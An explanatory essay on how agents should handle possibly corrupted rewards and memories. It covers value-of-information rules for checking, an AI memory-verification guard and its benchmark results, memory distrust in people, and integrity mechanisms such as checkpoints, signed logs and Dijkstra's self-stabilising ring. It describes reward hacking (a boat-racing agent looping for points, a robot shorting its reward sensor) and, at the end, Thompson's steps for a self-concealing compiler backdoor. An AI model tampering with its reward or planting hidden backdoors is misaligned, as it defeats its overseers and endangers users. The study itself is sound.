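An agent that doubts its records about the world usually still knows what it wants. In reinforcement learning, a program also has to learn what is good, from a reward signal it receives as it acts. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when that signal may be wrong. In one example, a program trained on a boat-racing game got a high reward by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In a hypothetical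 example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

Their first theorem is that no way of learning can be relied on if corruption can take any form. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew the truth from the start. Any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

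The proof pairs every world with one where the true rewards are reversed. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a situation that is truly worth 0.9 in one world is worth 0.1 in the other. The corruption also differs, so that the agent observes the same signals in both worlds and must behave the same way. If it collects a true reward of 70 over 100 steps in one world, it collects 30 in the other, and it can never find out which world it is in. The robot might suspect that the shower's reward is false and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes could equally be the false one.

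A limit on how much corruption there can be does not always help. Everitt and colleagues construct environments where only two situations give a false reward, and where the agent can move about freely and has plenty of good options. They test an agent that treats the signal only as evidence of the true reward, not as something to maximize. If ten situations might be corrupt, the agent's average loss in the worst case still approaches 0.9 per step, when the most it could earn is 1.

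This result shows a danger in setting ε by the overall error rate. If one option in a hundred falsely appears to be the best, only 1% of the readings are wrong, but an agent that looks for the best option will choose the wrong one every time. Everitt and colleagues find that an agent may be safer choosing at random among options that look good enough, provided there are many more of these than there are corrupt ones. Suppose 100 options have an observed value of at least 0.9, and no more than 5 of those values are false. An agent that chooses among these options at random can expect a true value of at least 0.855.

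Cross-checking goes further. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns what a situation is worth only while it is in that situation, so nothing ever contradicts a false reading there. But an agent might also learn about it from elsewhere, for example by watching an expert avoid it, reading a story about it or receiving a careful human evaluation. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can then learn the true rewards if, for every situation, at least one of these conditions holds:

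- It can observe the reward from a place that is certainly free of corruption.
- It can observe the reward from more than 2q places, where q is the largest number of places that could be corrupt.

Under the second condition, a majority vote always gives the right answer, for the same reason that the median of five gauges stays reliable when two are bad. The smallest example has two situations, at most one of them corrupt. If the agent gets reports from both that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, the reports must be true, since otherwise both situations would be corrupt. An agent that could observe each situation's reward only from within that situation would see the same 0 and 1, but either might be false.

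The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it observes, as it would with a damaged sensor. A supervisor who holds the same mistaken opinion everywhere would mislead the agent wherever it observes from. Without a limit on corruption, the agent still cannot tell a world where every report is true from one where every report is false in a consistent way.

### Choosing ε

Every method here needs a limit on how much can be wrong, whether it is ε, f or q. Huber treated ε as a known number. Nishimura and Ozaki treat it as part of the agent's preferences, so someone could infer it from the agent's choices but not from the agent's evidence. Two engineers with the same logs could have values of 0.1 and 0.2, and the first would restart the cooling line while the second would leave it off. Both would satisfy all the conditions, so the theory does not determine which of them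 is right.

The engineer can be unsure about ε without starting Hume's regress again. If she thinks 0.1 and 0.3 are equally likely to be right, she can use their average, 0.2, because the value of restarting falls linearly as ε rises. Restarting is then worth 0, so she leaves the line off. The regress returns if she also applies the worst-case rule to her doubts. If she reserves a tenth of the remaining weight for the worst case at every level, her model has less than a tenth of the weight after 22 levels, and she is close to paralysis.

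A track record is the obvious source for a better ε. Suppose people have checked 60 notes of the same kind and found them all correct. If one note in twenty were false, 60 correct notes in a row would occur less than 5% of the time, so an ε of 0.05 is a cautious choice. The record has to come from similar decisions, though, because forgers may concentrate on the few notes that matter most, and an undiscovered forgery counts in the record as a success. The engineer should also set a separate ε for each source.

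The worst-case rule can be too harsh even with the right ε, because it assumes that every model failure leads to the worst outcome. If the engineer's average loss from a failure is 15 rather than 40, she should restart the line for any ε up to 0.32, twice the earlier limit. An agent that always assumes the worst will turn down many good options, in this example losing 8 each time its readings were right. That may be reasonable against an intelligent forger, who will try to bring about the worst outcome, but that reason doesn't apply to a worn-out gauge.

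To decide whether to restart the line, the engineer only has to judge whether ε is above or below 0.16. She doesn't need to know whether it is 0.03 or 0.08, because she should restart in either case. If she can defend values on both sides of 0.16, more thought about ε is unlikely to settle it, and she would do better to learn more about the readings.

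## When to check before acting

An engineer who could defend values of ε both above and below 0.16 can try to learn more before restarting the cooling line. She could walk over to the gauges, ask a colleague or search the plant's files. The line stays off while she does any of these, so she first has to decide whether a check is worth the time.

### A check must be able to change the choice

Decision theorists call the expected gain from a check its value of information. *Value of Information* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should ask their users questions, credits the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. It measures information by how much better the final action should turn out, not by how much uncertainty goes away. Wang and colleagues take from Howard the principle that a check is worth nothing if no possible result would change what the agent does.

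Suppose the engineer can look at the pump and find out for certain whether anyone checked it. In the case without forgery, she would start the pump because of the note, with an expected value of 7.6. If she looks first, she can start the pump if it was checked, which is worth 10, and leave it off if it wasn't, which is worth 0. At a credence of 0.98 that someone checked it, looking first has an expected value of 9.8, so she should look if the drawbacks of looking amount to no more than 2.2. When forgery is likely, she would leave the pump off and gain nothing if she didn't look, so looking is worth about 8.2. Finding out which of twelve technicians wrote the note might remove more uncertainty than looking at the pump, but it is worth nothing if she trusts all twelve equally.

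It may seem natural to score a check by how far it lowers the expected loss of the planned action. Wang and colleagues show that this score can never be positive. Write R for the expected loss of going ahead. The score is then

R now − average R after the check − cost of the check.

An agent that follows Bayes' rule expects its credences to stay the same on average. If P(o) is the probability of result o, then for any possible state of the world z,

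sum over all results o of P(o) × P(z given o) = P(z).

Multiplying both sides by the loss in state z and summing over all states shows that the average R after the check equals R now. The score is therefore minus the cost of the check, so an agent that used it would never choose a check that has a cost.

If a stored address has a 10% chance of being wrong, and sending a parcel to a wrong address causes a loss of 100, the expected loss from sending it is 10. A check that is right 95% of the time has an 86% chance of confirming the address, which lowers the expected loss to about 0.6, and a 14% chance of contradicting it, which raises the expected loss to about 68. The average is still 10, so the check helps only if the agent can hold the parcel back when the check contradicts the address. If holding it back causes a loss of 10, the average loss falls to 1.9.

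This result assumes that a check only gathers information. If the engineer also tightened any loose valve she found, her visit could lower the expected loss of starting the pump directly.

### One address and two parcels

Wang and colleagues illustrate their model with a shipping address. The user supplied the address, the agent stored it sixty days ago, nothing contradicts it, and its recorded confidence is 0.72. If the agent is about to send routine printed documents, it should go ahead, because checking would be more trouble than a mistake. If it is about to send something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline to send the parcel if it can't. A score based only on the address's age, source and confidence would be the same in both cases.

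In the simplest version of the model, the agent has one check available and can proceed, check first or abstain. Write p for the chance that the address is wrong, θ for the cost of sending the parcel to a wrong address, κ for the cost of abstaining, c for the cost of the check and r for the probability that the check gives the right answer. The expected losses are:

proceed: θ × p

abstain: κ

check first: c + P(confirm) × min(θ × p⁺, κ) + P(contradict) × min(θ × p⁻, κ)

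Here p⁺ is the chance that the address is wrong after a check confirms it, and p⁻ is the chance that it is wrong after a check contradicts it. After either result, the agent can still send the parcel or hold it back, so it chooses the option with the smaller loss.

Suppose p is 0.1, r is 0.95, the check costs 1 and abstaining costs 10. The check confirms the address with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. This gives p⁺ = 0.005/0.86, or about 0.006, and p⁻ = 0.095/0.14, or about 0.68.

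If a mistake costs less than 10/0.68, or about 14.7, the agent would send the parcel even after a contradicting result, so the check can't change anything. Above that, it would send the parcel after a confirming result and hold it back after a contradicting one. Its expected loss from checking is then

1 + 0.14 × 10 + 0.005θ = 2.4 + 0.005θ.

Proceeding without a check has a loss of 0.1θ, which is lower than the loss from checking until θ reaches about 25. Abstaining has a loss of 10, which is lower than the loss from checking once θ exceeds 1,520. The agent should therefore proceed without checking when θ is below about 25, check when it is between 25 and 1,520, and abstain without checking when it is higher.

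| Cost of a mistake (θ) | Proceed | Check first | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Proceed |
| 20 | 2 | 2.5 | 10 | Proceed |
| 100 | 10 | 2.9 | 10 | Check |
| 1,000 | 100 | 7.4 | 10 | Check |
| 2,000 | 200 | 11 | 10 | Abstain |

The agent should stop checking once a mistake costs more than 1,720. In 5 cases out of 1,000, the address is wrong and the check confirms it anyway. Above that threshold, this remaining risk is too large for the agent to send the parcel even after a confirmation. It would hold the parcel back whatever the result, so it should save the cost of the check.

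The range in which checking makes sense depends heavily on how reliable the check is. The limits below assume the other numbers are unchanged.

| Reliability of the check | Check when a mistake costs |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than 20 |
| 99% | 21 to 7,920 |
| 95% | 25 to 1,520 |
| 80% | 45 to 320 |
| 60% | 87 to 120 |
| 55% | never |

A perfect check has no upper limit here. Wang and colleagues prove that this is true whenever the check costs less than (1 − p) × κ, which is 9 in this example.

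The agent also needs to estimate how likely the memory is to be wrong, though that estimate alone isn't enough to decide whether to check. If the address had only a 1% chance of being wrong, the agent should check when the loss from a mistake is between about 167 and 16,820.

The upper limit also rises if the agent can make a second check whose errors are independent of the first one's. With two such checks, each costing 1 and right 95% of the time, the agent should decline outright only when a mistake costs more than about 25,000. But if the second check would repeat the first one's error, as a second look at the same broken gauge would, the limit stays at 1,520. A forger can also make a check worthless. If the engineer tries to confirm a suspicious message by calling the phone number in it, she will get the same answer whether the message is genuine or forged.

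### Choosing among several checks

Most actions depend on more than one remembered fact. Wang and colleagues distinguish memories that are merely relevant to a task from those that support the proposed action. They call a supporting memory critical if an error in it would materially change the loss. A search of the memory store returns everything relevant, but the agent should focus on checking the critical memories.

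An agent that considers one check at a time can give up too early. Suppose a parcel will arrive only if both the address and the delivery code are right, and each has an independent 30% chance of being wrong. Losing the parcel costs 100, abstaining costs 10, and a perfect check of either fact costs 1. Confirming the address alone leaves an expected loss of 30, so the agent would still abstain, and the check seems worthless. But if the agent plans to check the code after confirming the address, its expected loss is

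1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (1 + 0.3 × 10) = 6.8.

This is better than abstaining, so Wang and colleagues have their agent look two checks ahead whenever no single check seems worthwhile. During development, turning this feature on raised the share of proposed safe actions that the agent carried out from 17% to 100%, and raised its average spending on checks from 0.06 to 1.21.

### A test with altered memories

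Wang and colleagues built these rules into a program called AMV-Guard, which examines each consequential action before an AI agent carries it out. The program works in four steps:

1. It lists the facts that the action depends on and the memories that support them.
2. It estimates the chance that each memory is wrong from its age, source, agreement with other memories and stated confidence.
3. It calculates the value of each available check, runs the best one if its value is positive, updates its estimates and repeats.
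4. It then approves the action or declines it. If a check shows that a necessary fact is almost certainly false, it sends the agent back to make a new plan.

They tested the program on messaging and phone-settings tasks in the ToolSandbox simulated environment. They prepared 3,520 cases and kept 640 for the final test, which they ran three times with different random check results. In some cases the hidden state hadn't changed, and in others it had changed in a way that didn't matter. The rest included cases where one or more important facts had changed, no check was available, two checks contradicted each other, or the agent could choose between an unreliable check that used few resources and a reliable one that used more.

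They compared AMV-Guard with an agent that always proceeded and one that ran every usable check its budget allowed. EnvProbe, adapted from earlier work, chooses which beliefs to test based on features such as age and importance. Before acting, CTA weighs the resources that gathering information would use. A static version of AMV-Guard had the same information but chose its checks in advance, without reconsidering after each result.

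| Method | Harmful approvals | Cases with an approved action | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed | Raw harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 100% | 0 | 68.23% | 68.75% |
| Check everything | 23.67% | 62.67% | 1.976 | 74.58% | 28.02% |
| EnvProbe | 49.00% | 87.00% | 2.018 | 74.48% | 52.19% |
| CTA | 63.61% | 96.89% | 0.123 | 67.71% | 65.89% |
| Static version | 0% | 38.83% | 1.843 | 72.34% | 6.82% |
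| AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.17% | 1.219 | 73.91% | 7.03% |

Harmful approvals are cases where a method let the agent carry out a harmful action it had originally proposed. They exclude the 40 cases in each run where the agent misunderstood the task or chose the wrong action from the start. Raw harm includes those cases, along with harm from later plans. Checking memories does little to help an agent that has misunderstood what the user wants, which helps explain why raw harm was still 7.03% when the guard approved no harmful proposals.

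AMV-Guard approved every safe original proposal. Its approval rate was only 44.17% because two-thirds of the original proposals were harmful, and the remaining approvals were for revised plans. In 31.83% of cases the agent finished without needing an approved action, for example because it found the task already done. In the other 24%, the guard declined.

The gap between 0% and 23.67% comes mainly from a rule for declining when the remaining risk is too high, rather than from better choices of what to check. The agent that checked everything lacked this rule, so it often went ahead after an unreliable check. The static version had the rule and, like AMV-Guard, had no harmful approvals. AMV-Guard used 33.9% fewer resources on checks than the static version, and its approval rate was 5.33 percentage points higher. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other language models and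 again found that AMV-Guard used fewer resources. With one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, AMV-Guard also completed fewer tasks than the static version, 70.16% against 74.79%, and caused slightly more raw harm.

The estimates of error mattered even more. When AMV-Guard used the agent's stated confidence uncorrected, it ran no checks and approved harmful actions in 65.83% of cases. With corrected estimates, it approved no harmful actions. An agent that is overconfident about its memories will therefore see no reason to check them, even if its rule for choosing checks is sound.

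In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the action and the memories the same and changed only the size of the possible loss. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. At the high level, it approved no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the size of the loss approved them in 64.2% of cases. But at the medium level, AMV-Guard also approved harmful actions in 64.2% of cases. An agent that weighs possible losses will let some errors through by design, and how many depends on the values someone assigned to each kind of loss.

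### A weaker result in a second environment

AppWorld is another simulated environment, where agents carry out tasks in everyday apps. Wang and colleagues ran each of 100 tasks there twice, once with accurate memories and once with stale ones. They carried over only the rule for deciding when to check and when to stop, and gave the agent a single combined check for each action.

AMV-Guard approved harmful actions in 7.89% of the cases it could assess, compared with 18.95% for always proceeding and 6.32% for checking everything. It allowed only 70.53% of the safe proposals and completed 28% of the tasks, compared with 35.5% for always proceeding and 11% for checking everything. The static version approved harmful actions in 8.42% of cases and completed 30.5% of the tasks. With only 100 tasks, these small differences could easily be due to chance, although AMV-Guard spent about 21% less on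 checks than the static version.

The guard also can't check a fact it hasn't listed. When Wang and colleagues gave it tasks from an unfamiliar domain, it missed some relevant facts, and harmful approvals rose to 15.19%. The ToolSandbox result of 0% therefore applies to familiar kinds of action, and only to harms the simulator can measure.

### How people choose their checks

People seem to give too much weight to the cost of a check. In *A robust preference for cheap-and-easy strategies over reliable strategies*, Nash, Wade and colleagues asked students to imagine that someone had challenged one of their memories. The students listed five ways to find out whether the event had happened, then rated each one's reliability, its cost and how likely they were to use it. They most often suggested asking someone else. Cost predicted their choices about twice as strongly as reliability did.

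In a third experiment, 183 people imagined witnessing an incident in which someone was badly hurt. Some wanted to verify their memory for a police statement, and others for a story at a family dinner. The police group thought accuracy mattered more and said they were slightly more likely to carry out their checks, but they preferred cheap checks to reliable ones just as strongly. (These were all ratings of imagined checks, so people might behave differently if the police really were waiting.)

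A check with a smaller penalty can still be the worse choice if it is less accurate. ToolSandbox included a choice between a check with a penalty of 1 that was right 70% of the time and a perfect check with a penalty of 3. With the parcel example's other numbers, the first check gives an expected loss of 4.4 + 0.03θ whenever it could change the decision, while the perfect check gives a loss of 4. If the agent can make only one check, the perfect one is better at every level of stakes where checking is worthwhile.

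### When checking creates doubt

The formulas assume that a check leaves an agent no worse off, apart from the resources it used. But in people, repeating a check can weaken trust in the memory of having made it. This matters especially in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), where about 80% of patients check things repeatedly.

In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003), the psychologists van den Hout and Kindt reported three experiments with a virtual gas stove. Healthy volunteers turned on three of the six gas rings, turned them off and checked them. Half the volunteers then repeated this about twenty times with different rings, while the others did the same with virtual light bulbs. Finally, everyone checked the stove once more and answered questions about that check.

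Both groups remembered equally well which rings they had checked. But those who had repeatedly checked the stove had less vivid and detailed memories of the last check and were less confident that they remembered it correctly. The light-bulb group showed no such change. The third experiment gave the same result without the initial memory test, which might have made the light-bulb group unusually alert at the end. Van den Hout and Kindt suggest that people process a familiar task by its general meaning and take in fewer of its sights and sounds, so their memory of it is less vivid and they trust it less.

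Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault (2006), in *Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust*, found in a study of 50 students that the loss of confidence also occurs with real stoves. Coles, Radomsky and Horng (2006), in *Exploring the boundaries of memory distrust from repeated checking*, report that it appears after relatively few checks.

Repeated checking may also make memory slightly less accurate, though. *OCD-like checking in the lab* (van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, 2017) combined 28 studies and found that repeated checking lowered confidence, vividness and detail by about 0.9 standard deviations each. In the 17 studies with suitable data, it also found a much smaller decline in accuracy, about 0.34 standard deviations, which most of the individual studies had been too small to detect.

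The researchers also ran a new version of the experiment with 88 students and recorded which items each student checked. The students usually remembered their instructions correctly, but fewer than half had checked exactly the right items. Someone can therefore correctly remember what they were supposed to check without having checked it properly. The students also became faster over about the first ten trials, which fits the idea that checking becomes automatic.

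Lower confidence can in turn lead to more checking. The review *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* describes an experiment in which people whose confidence in their memory had been lowered felt more doubt and stronger urges to check. A person who checks the stove until they feel sure may therefore never reach that point.

The value of information gives a better rule for when to stop checking. In the parcel example, a single confirmation reduces the chance of error from 10% to about 0.6%. A second independent check is worth making only if a mistake would cost more than about 281. A second look at the same stove by the same person is not independent, so it is worth less. Someone who expects to doubt their memory later could write down the result and time of the first check.

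### Memory distrust syndrome

In 1982, Gisli Gudjonsson and James MacKeith described a more serious loss of trust in memory, which they had seen in criminal cases and called memory distrust syndrome. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to immediate and delayed suggestibility* quotes Gudjonsson's later definition, in which people come to distrust their recollections profoundly and are therefore "particularly susceptible to relying on external cues and suggestions". Mild distrust of memory is common and may cause no trouble, but people with the syndrome distrust their memory so much that they cannot give the police reliable statements.

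Distrust of one's own memory may contribute to what researchers call internalised false confessions, in which the police persuade an innocent person that they committed the crime. A suspect who does not trust their memory may accept that they did something they can't remember. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* distinguishes these confessions from those of suspects who give in to pressure but still know they are innocent.

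Much of this evidence comes from individual cases, and the results from studies of larger groups are more mixed. According to *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, people who distrust their memory accept misinformation more readily, but they score about the same as others on tests of compliance and of suggestibility under questioning. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* separately measures two kinds of distrust, the fear of remembering things that did not happen and the fear of forgetting things that did. The second fear seems more likely to make someone believe an accusation about an event they don't remember.

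Someone who stops trusting their memory has to rely on other evidence, which may be weaker. Suppose the engineer remembers closing a valve, but a colleague insists that it is open. Without either piece of evidence, she would think the two possibilities equally likely. She is 20 times more likely to have this memory if the valve is closed than if it is open, and her colleague is three times more likely to make this claim if it is open than if it is closed. Taking both into account, her credence that the valve is closed should be 20/23, or about 0.87. If she ignores her memory and counts only her colleague's claim, her credence falls to 0.25, although her memory was the better evidence. If she has good reason to distrust her memory, she should check the valve before accepting her colleague's word.

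## Falling back on something already verified

Sometimes the engineer cannot check the valve. The only door to it may be locked, or every gauge that could show its state may run on the same faulty power supply. She then needs an anchor, which is something she can return to when her records fail because she has already verified it or because it is safe without verification.

An anchor can be a belief that she holds fixed and reasons from while she questions others, such as where the main drain runs. It can be a state that she knows was good and can restart from, such as last month's tested copy of the control computer's settings. It can also be an action that does little harm whatever is true, such as turning down the heat under a tank, which she can take without settling the facts.

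### One foundation or a ship at sea

Descartes hoped to rebuild everything on one certain belief, but you can't infer anything about a valve from "I am thinking". He adopted provisional rules to live by while he searched for more certainty. In his *Discourse on the Method* he compared himself to a traveller lost in a forest, who should pick a direction and keep walking, since that will at least get him out of the middle. He allowed such rules only in practical life, and would not accept a theoretical claim until he was certain of it.

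The philosopher and economist Otto Neurath thought that theory also needs provisional rules. In *Protocol Sentences* he denied that science can start from statements that are beyond doubt, and compared people to "sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea". In an earlier version, from 1921, the sailors replace each beam as soon as they remove it, and the rest of the ship supports the work.

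On this view, the engineer can question any of her beliefs, but not all of them at once. If she suspects a gauge, she can test it using the manual and the known output of the pump. Next month she may use the same gauge to find a misprint in the manual. Unlike Wittgenstein's hinges, the beliefs she relies on need to stay fixed only for one repair.

Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that shipbuilders can replace planks one by one only in a dock, not on the open sea. Their objection is a useful warning, because an agent that deletes a doubtful record before it has a better one may lose something its other records depended on. It would do better to keep the old record, marked as doubtful, until a replacement has passed a check.

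Neurath's method also requires most of the records to be sound. If most of the engineer's records come from one forger, she can correct each of them using the others and end up with a consistent set of falsehoods. She then needs a copy or a device that the forger could not reach.

### Saving a good state and returning to it

The simplest version is a saved copy. A computer system that uses checkpoint and rollback works as follows:

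1. While the system is passing its tests, it saves a copy of its whole state, called a checkpoint.
2. It goes on working and keeps a list of the inputs it receives.
3. When a test fails, it discards its current state and loads the checkpoint.
4. It repeats the work it has lost, using the listed inputs if they still seem sound.

This protects against any damage that happened after the checkpoint. The system loses the work it cannot repeat, and it cannot take back a message it has sent or a parcel it has posted. Saving more often reduces the lost work but takes time. If each save takes time C, failures come a time M apart on average, and the system saves at intervals of T, the share of time it loses is roughly

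C/T + T/(2M),

which is smallest when T = √(2CM). With saves that take two minutes and one failure a day, the system should save about every 76 minutes, and it will lose about 5% of its time.

A more serious problem is that the copy may already contain the fault. If a fault appears on Tuesday and nobody notices until Friday, Thursday night's copy contains it too. With nightly copies and faults that can go unnoticed for ten days, the engineer needs copies going back eleven days. Systems with several computers also have to coordinate their copies. If each computer saves at a slightly different moment, the pump's copy may include a command that, according to the control room's copy, was never sent. Restoring both would put the system in a state that never existed.

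AI agents can do something similar with their own notes. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, gave an agent one tool for saving its progress and "verified facts", and another for clearing everything else it had accumulated. They tested it on 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose harder questions take long chains of web research. With Claude Sonnet 4, the tools raised accuracy from 60.2% to 65.0%. The tools made almost no difference with a much smaller model until the researchers trained it to use them, after which accuracy rose from 19.4% to 42.8%.

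So a clean restart can help an agent finish a long task. The scores do not show that the saved facts are true, because the agent itself decides what counts as verified. If it misreads a web page and saves the mistake, the mistake remains after the reset clears the page from its working memory.

### Measuring each program before it runs

A forger who can alter the control computer's programs may alter its tests too. One defence is a hardware root of trust, a small component that starts first and that other programs cannot rewrite. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. When the computer starts:

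1. Code fixed in the hardware takes the fingerprint of the next program before running it.
2. It adds the fingerprint to a protected register, using the rule new value = hash(old value, fingerprint). Programs can add to the register but cannot set it back.
3. The next program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system.
4. A security chip signs the final value, and another computer compares it with the value it expects.

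An altered program cannot hide the change, because the previous program recorded the altered program's fingerprint before it ran. The altered program can add more entries to the register, but it has no practical way to choose entries that produce the expected value. Some computers also block any program that lacks an approved signature.

This protects against altered programs at start-up. It can miss an attack on a program already running, and it does not reveal flaws in the approved version. Someone also has to update the expected value after every legitimate update, and everyone has to trust the hardware maker. Above all, the fingerprint does not show whether the data is accurate. For example, a pressure gauge with a blocked inlet can run the right program and still give a false reading.

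### Keeping a history that nobody can quietly change

A signed, append-only log protects past entries. Each entry comes with a hash that depends on the one before it:

h(n) = hash(h(n − 1), entry n).

If someone changes Monday's entry, every hash from Monday onwards changes. The writer signs the latest hash with a secret key and sends it to several outsiders. Without the outsiders, a thief with the key could rewrite the whole log and sign the new version, or delete the last week. The outsiders can also compare the hashes they receive to catch a writer who gives them different logs, as the lying manager gave different orders to the engineer and the technician. Some logs arrange their hashes in a tree, so that a reader needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million.

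Suppose the note "pump checked" is in such a log, and the outsiders received a hash covering it on Monday. If the forger first reached the plant on Tuesday, the engineer can rule him out as the note's author. But the log preserves false entries as well as true ones, so if a technician wrote the note without going near the pump, the log proves only that the note existed by Monday. The plant also can no longer erase anything. It can correct a mistake only by adding another entry, and a private detail stays in the log for good.

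### Forgetting on purpose

An agent may also need to return to earlier beliefs because the world has changed, even if nobody has touched its memory. In stabilised forgetting, an agent that thinks its environment has changed discards what it has learned and returns to its original prior. Caprio and Seidenfeld treat this as the extreme case of intentional forgetting, their term for an agent reversing some of its learning. In a milder version, the agent drops only the latest evidence. The engineer whose doubts grew when she noticed the colour of the ink could reverse that change by setting the observation aside.

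Moens and Zénon (2019), in *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection*, calculate how slowly an agent adapts if it never forgets. Suppose a valve has worked v times and failed u times, and then breaks. The agent needs v − u + 1 further failures before it estimates that failure is more likely than success. After 200 successes and 10 failures, it needs 191 further failures.

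The agent can also forget partially, by giving a weight w to what it has learned and 1 − w to its original prior:

new starting belief ∝ (learned belief)^w × (original prior)^(1 − w).

For a simple record of successes and failures, this multiplies both past totals by w. In the table, the agent starts out thinking every success rate is equally likely, and it forgets once, just before counting the first new failure.

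| Weight on what it has learned (w) | Credence that the valve will work next time, after one failure | Failures in a row before it expects failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 191 |
| 0.5 | 0.935 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 0.875 | 20 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 1 |

Complete forgetting is best if the valve has broken, but if the failure was bad luck, the agent has thrown away 210 useful observations. Moens (2018) warns in *The Hierarchical Adaptive Forgetting Variational Filter* that forgetting in response to noise can be very harmful.

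The weight should therefore depend on how likely a change is. *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* (Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts, 2011) sets it according to the probability that no change has occurred. Suppose the agent initially sees a 1% chance that the valve changed just before the first failure, and would have to learn about the valve from scratch after a change. One failure raises that chance to about 9%, two in a row to 54%, and three to 93%. The agent should keep most of its memory after one failure and very little after three.

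Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts used their model to study people choosing repeatedly among six options whose payoffs sometimes changed abruptly. One participant seemed at times to detect a change that had not happened. In other versions of the experiment, the researchers did not tell participants that sudden changes were possible, and participants did not notice them. An agent may therefore need to know in advance that its world can change, or it will treat evidence of a change as noise.

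In Moens's own method, the agent learns how much to forget, and it needs more evidence of a change after a long stable period. This assumes that change becomes less likely the longer things stay the same, and Moens accepts that this may not always be true. It would be a bad assumption for a valve that wears out, because the valve becomes more likely to fail as it ages.

Stabilised forgetting protects an agent from continuing to believe things that are no longer true, but the agent also loses whatever it learned that is still true. A saboteur who can stage three surprising failures can make the agent discard accurate memories. The agent also needs its original prior to be intact, as does an agent that relies on an ur-prior.

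### A ring that recovers from any state

All these methods need some trusted memory, such as a copy, a key or a prior. In *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (1974), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra showed how a group of machines can recover without any. He calls a system self-stabilising if it is certain to reach a correct state after a finite number of moves, whatever its starting state and the order of the moves. As far as he knew, whether any interesting system could do this had been an open question for more than a year.

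Suppose four pumps share a power supply that can start only one of them at a time. They form a ring. Each pump stores a number from 0 to 3 and can read the number of the pump before it. A pump may start its motor only while it has what Dijkstra calls a privilege, and the ring is in a correct state when exactly one pump has one. The rules are:

- Pump 0 has a privilege when its number equals pump 3's. Its move is to add 1 to its own number, going from 3 back to 0.
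- Pumps 1, 2 and 3 each have a privilege when their number differs from that of the pump before them. Their move is to copy that number.

Dijkstra's rules work for machines numbered 0 to N if each can store more than N different values. In the run below, a fault has scrambled all four numbers. Pumps move one at a time, and any pump with a privilege may go next.

| Moves so far | Numbers of pumps 0, 1, 2, 3 | Pumps with a privilege | Next to move |
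|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |

At first all four pumps may start at once. After three moves only one may, and from then on the privilege travels round the ring. Other starting numbers or a different order of moves might take longer, but the ring always gets there, for these reasons:

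1. Some pump always has a privilege. If pumps 1, 2 and 3 all match the pump before them, all four numbers are equal, so pump 0 has one.
2. A pump that moves loses its privilege and can give one only to the next pump. The number of privileges therefore never rises, and a ring with one privilege keeps exactly one.
3. Pump 0 always gets another turn. Until it moves, pump 1 can copy at most once, pump 2 at most twice and pump 3 at most three times. After six moves at the latest, only pump 0 can go.
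4. Pumps 1, 2 and 3 hold at most three of the four numbers between them, and only pump 0 can bring in a number that they lack. As it counts upwards, it must reach one that no other pump holds.
5. Pump 0 cannot move again until pump 3 has that number too, and pump 3 can get it only through pumps 1 and 2. By then all four numbers are equal, and only pump 0 has a privilege.

Hoepman (1999) proves in *Self-stabilizing mutual exclusion on a ring, even if K = N* that four pumps need only three numbers. Once pump 3 has copied a number that pump 0 brought in, pumps 0, 2 and 3 all hold it. Pump 1 can hold at most one of the other two numbers, so at least one is still unused.

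Pump 0 has to follow a different rule from the rest. Dijkstra (1973), in *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control*, explains that four identical machines could start in a symmetrical pattern such as 0, 1, 0, 1. If opposite machines then moved one after the other, they would make the same change and restore the symmetry each time, so the ring could never reach a state with a single privilege.

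The method works from any starting numbers, provided the program in each pump is intact, including the part that makes pump 0 different. Faults must also pause for long enough, because a ring whose numbers keep changing at random may never settle. Until it settles, two pumps may start together, and a pump's own number and its neighbour's are not enough to show whether this can still happen.

Dijkstra's ring also recovers without finding out what its numbers were before the fault, because any state with one privilege is correct. The same method cannot help the engineer find out whether someone checked the pump, because that is a question about the past.

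### When the alteration hides itself

People might try to confirm that a program is intact by reading it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that this may not be enough. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code. The compiler has source code of its own, which an earlier copy of the compiler translates. An attacker can exploit this in four steps:

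1. He adds an instruction to the compiler's source code, so that whenever it translates the login program it secretly adds a password known to him.
2. He adds a second instruction, so that whenever it translates the compiler it inserts both instructions.
3. He translates this source code and installs the resulting compiler.
4. He deletes both instructions from the source code.

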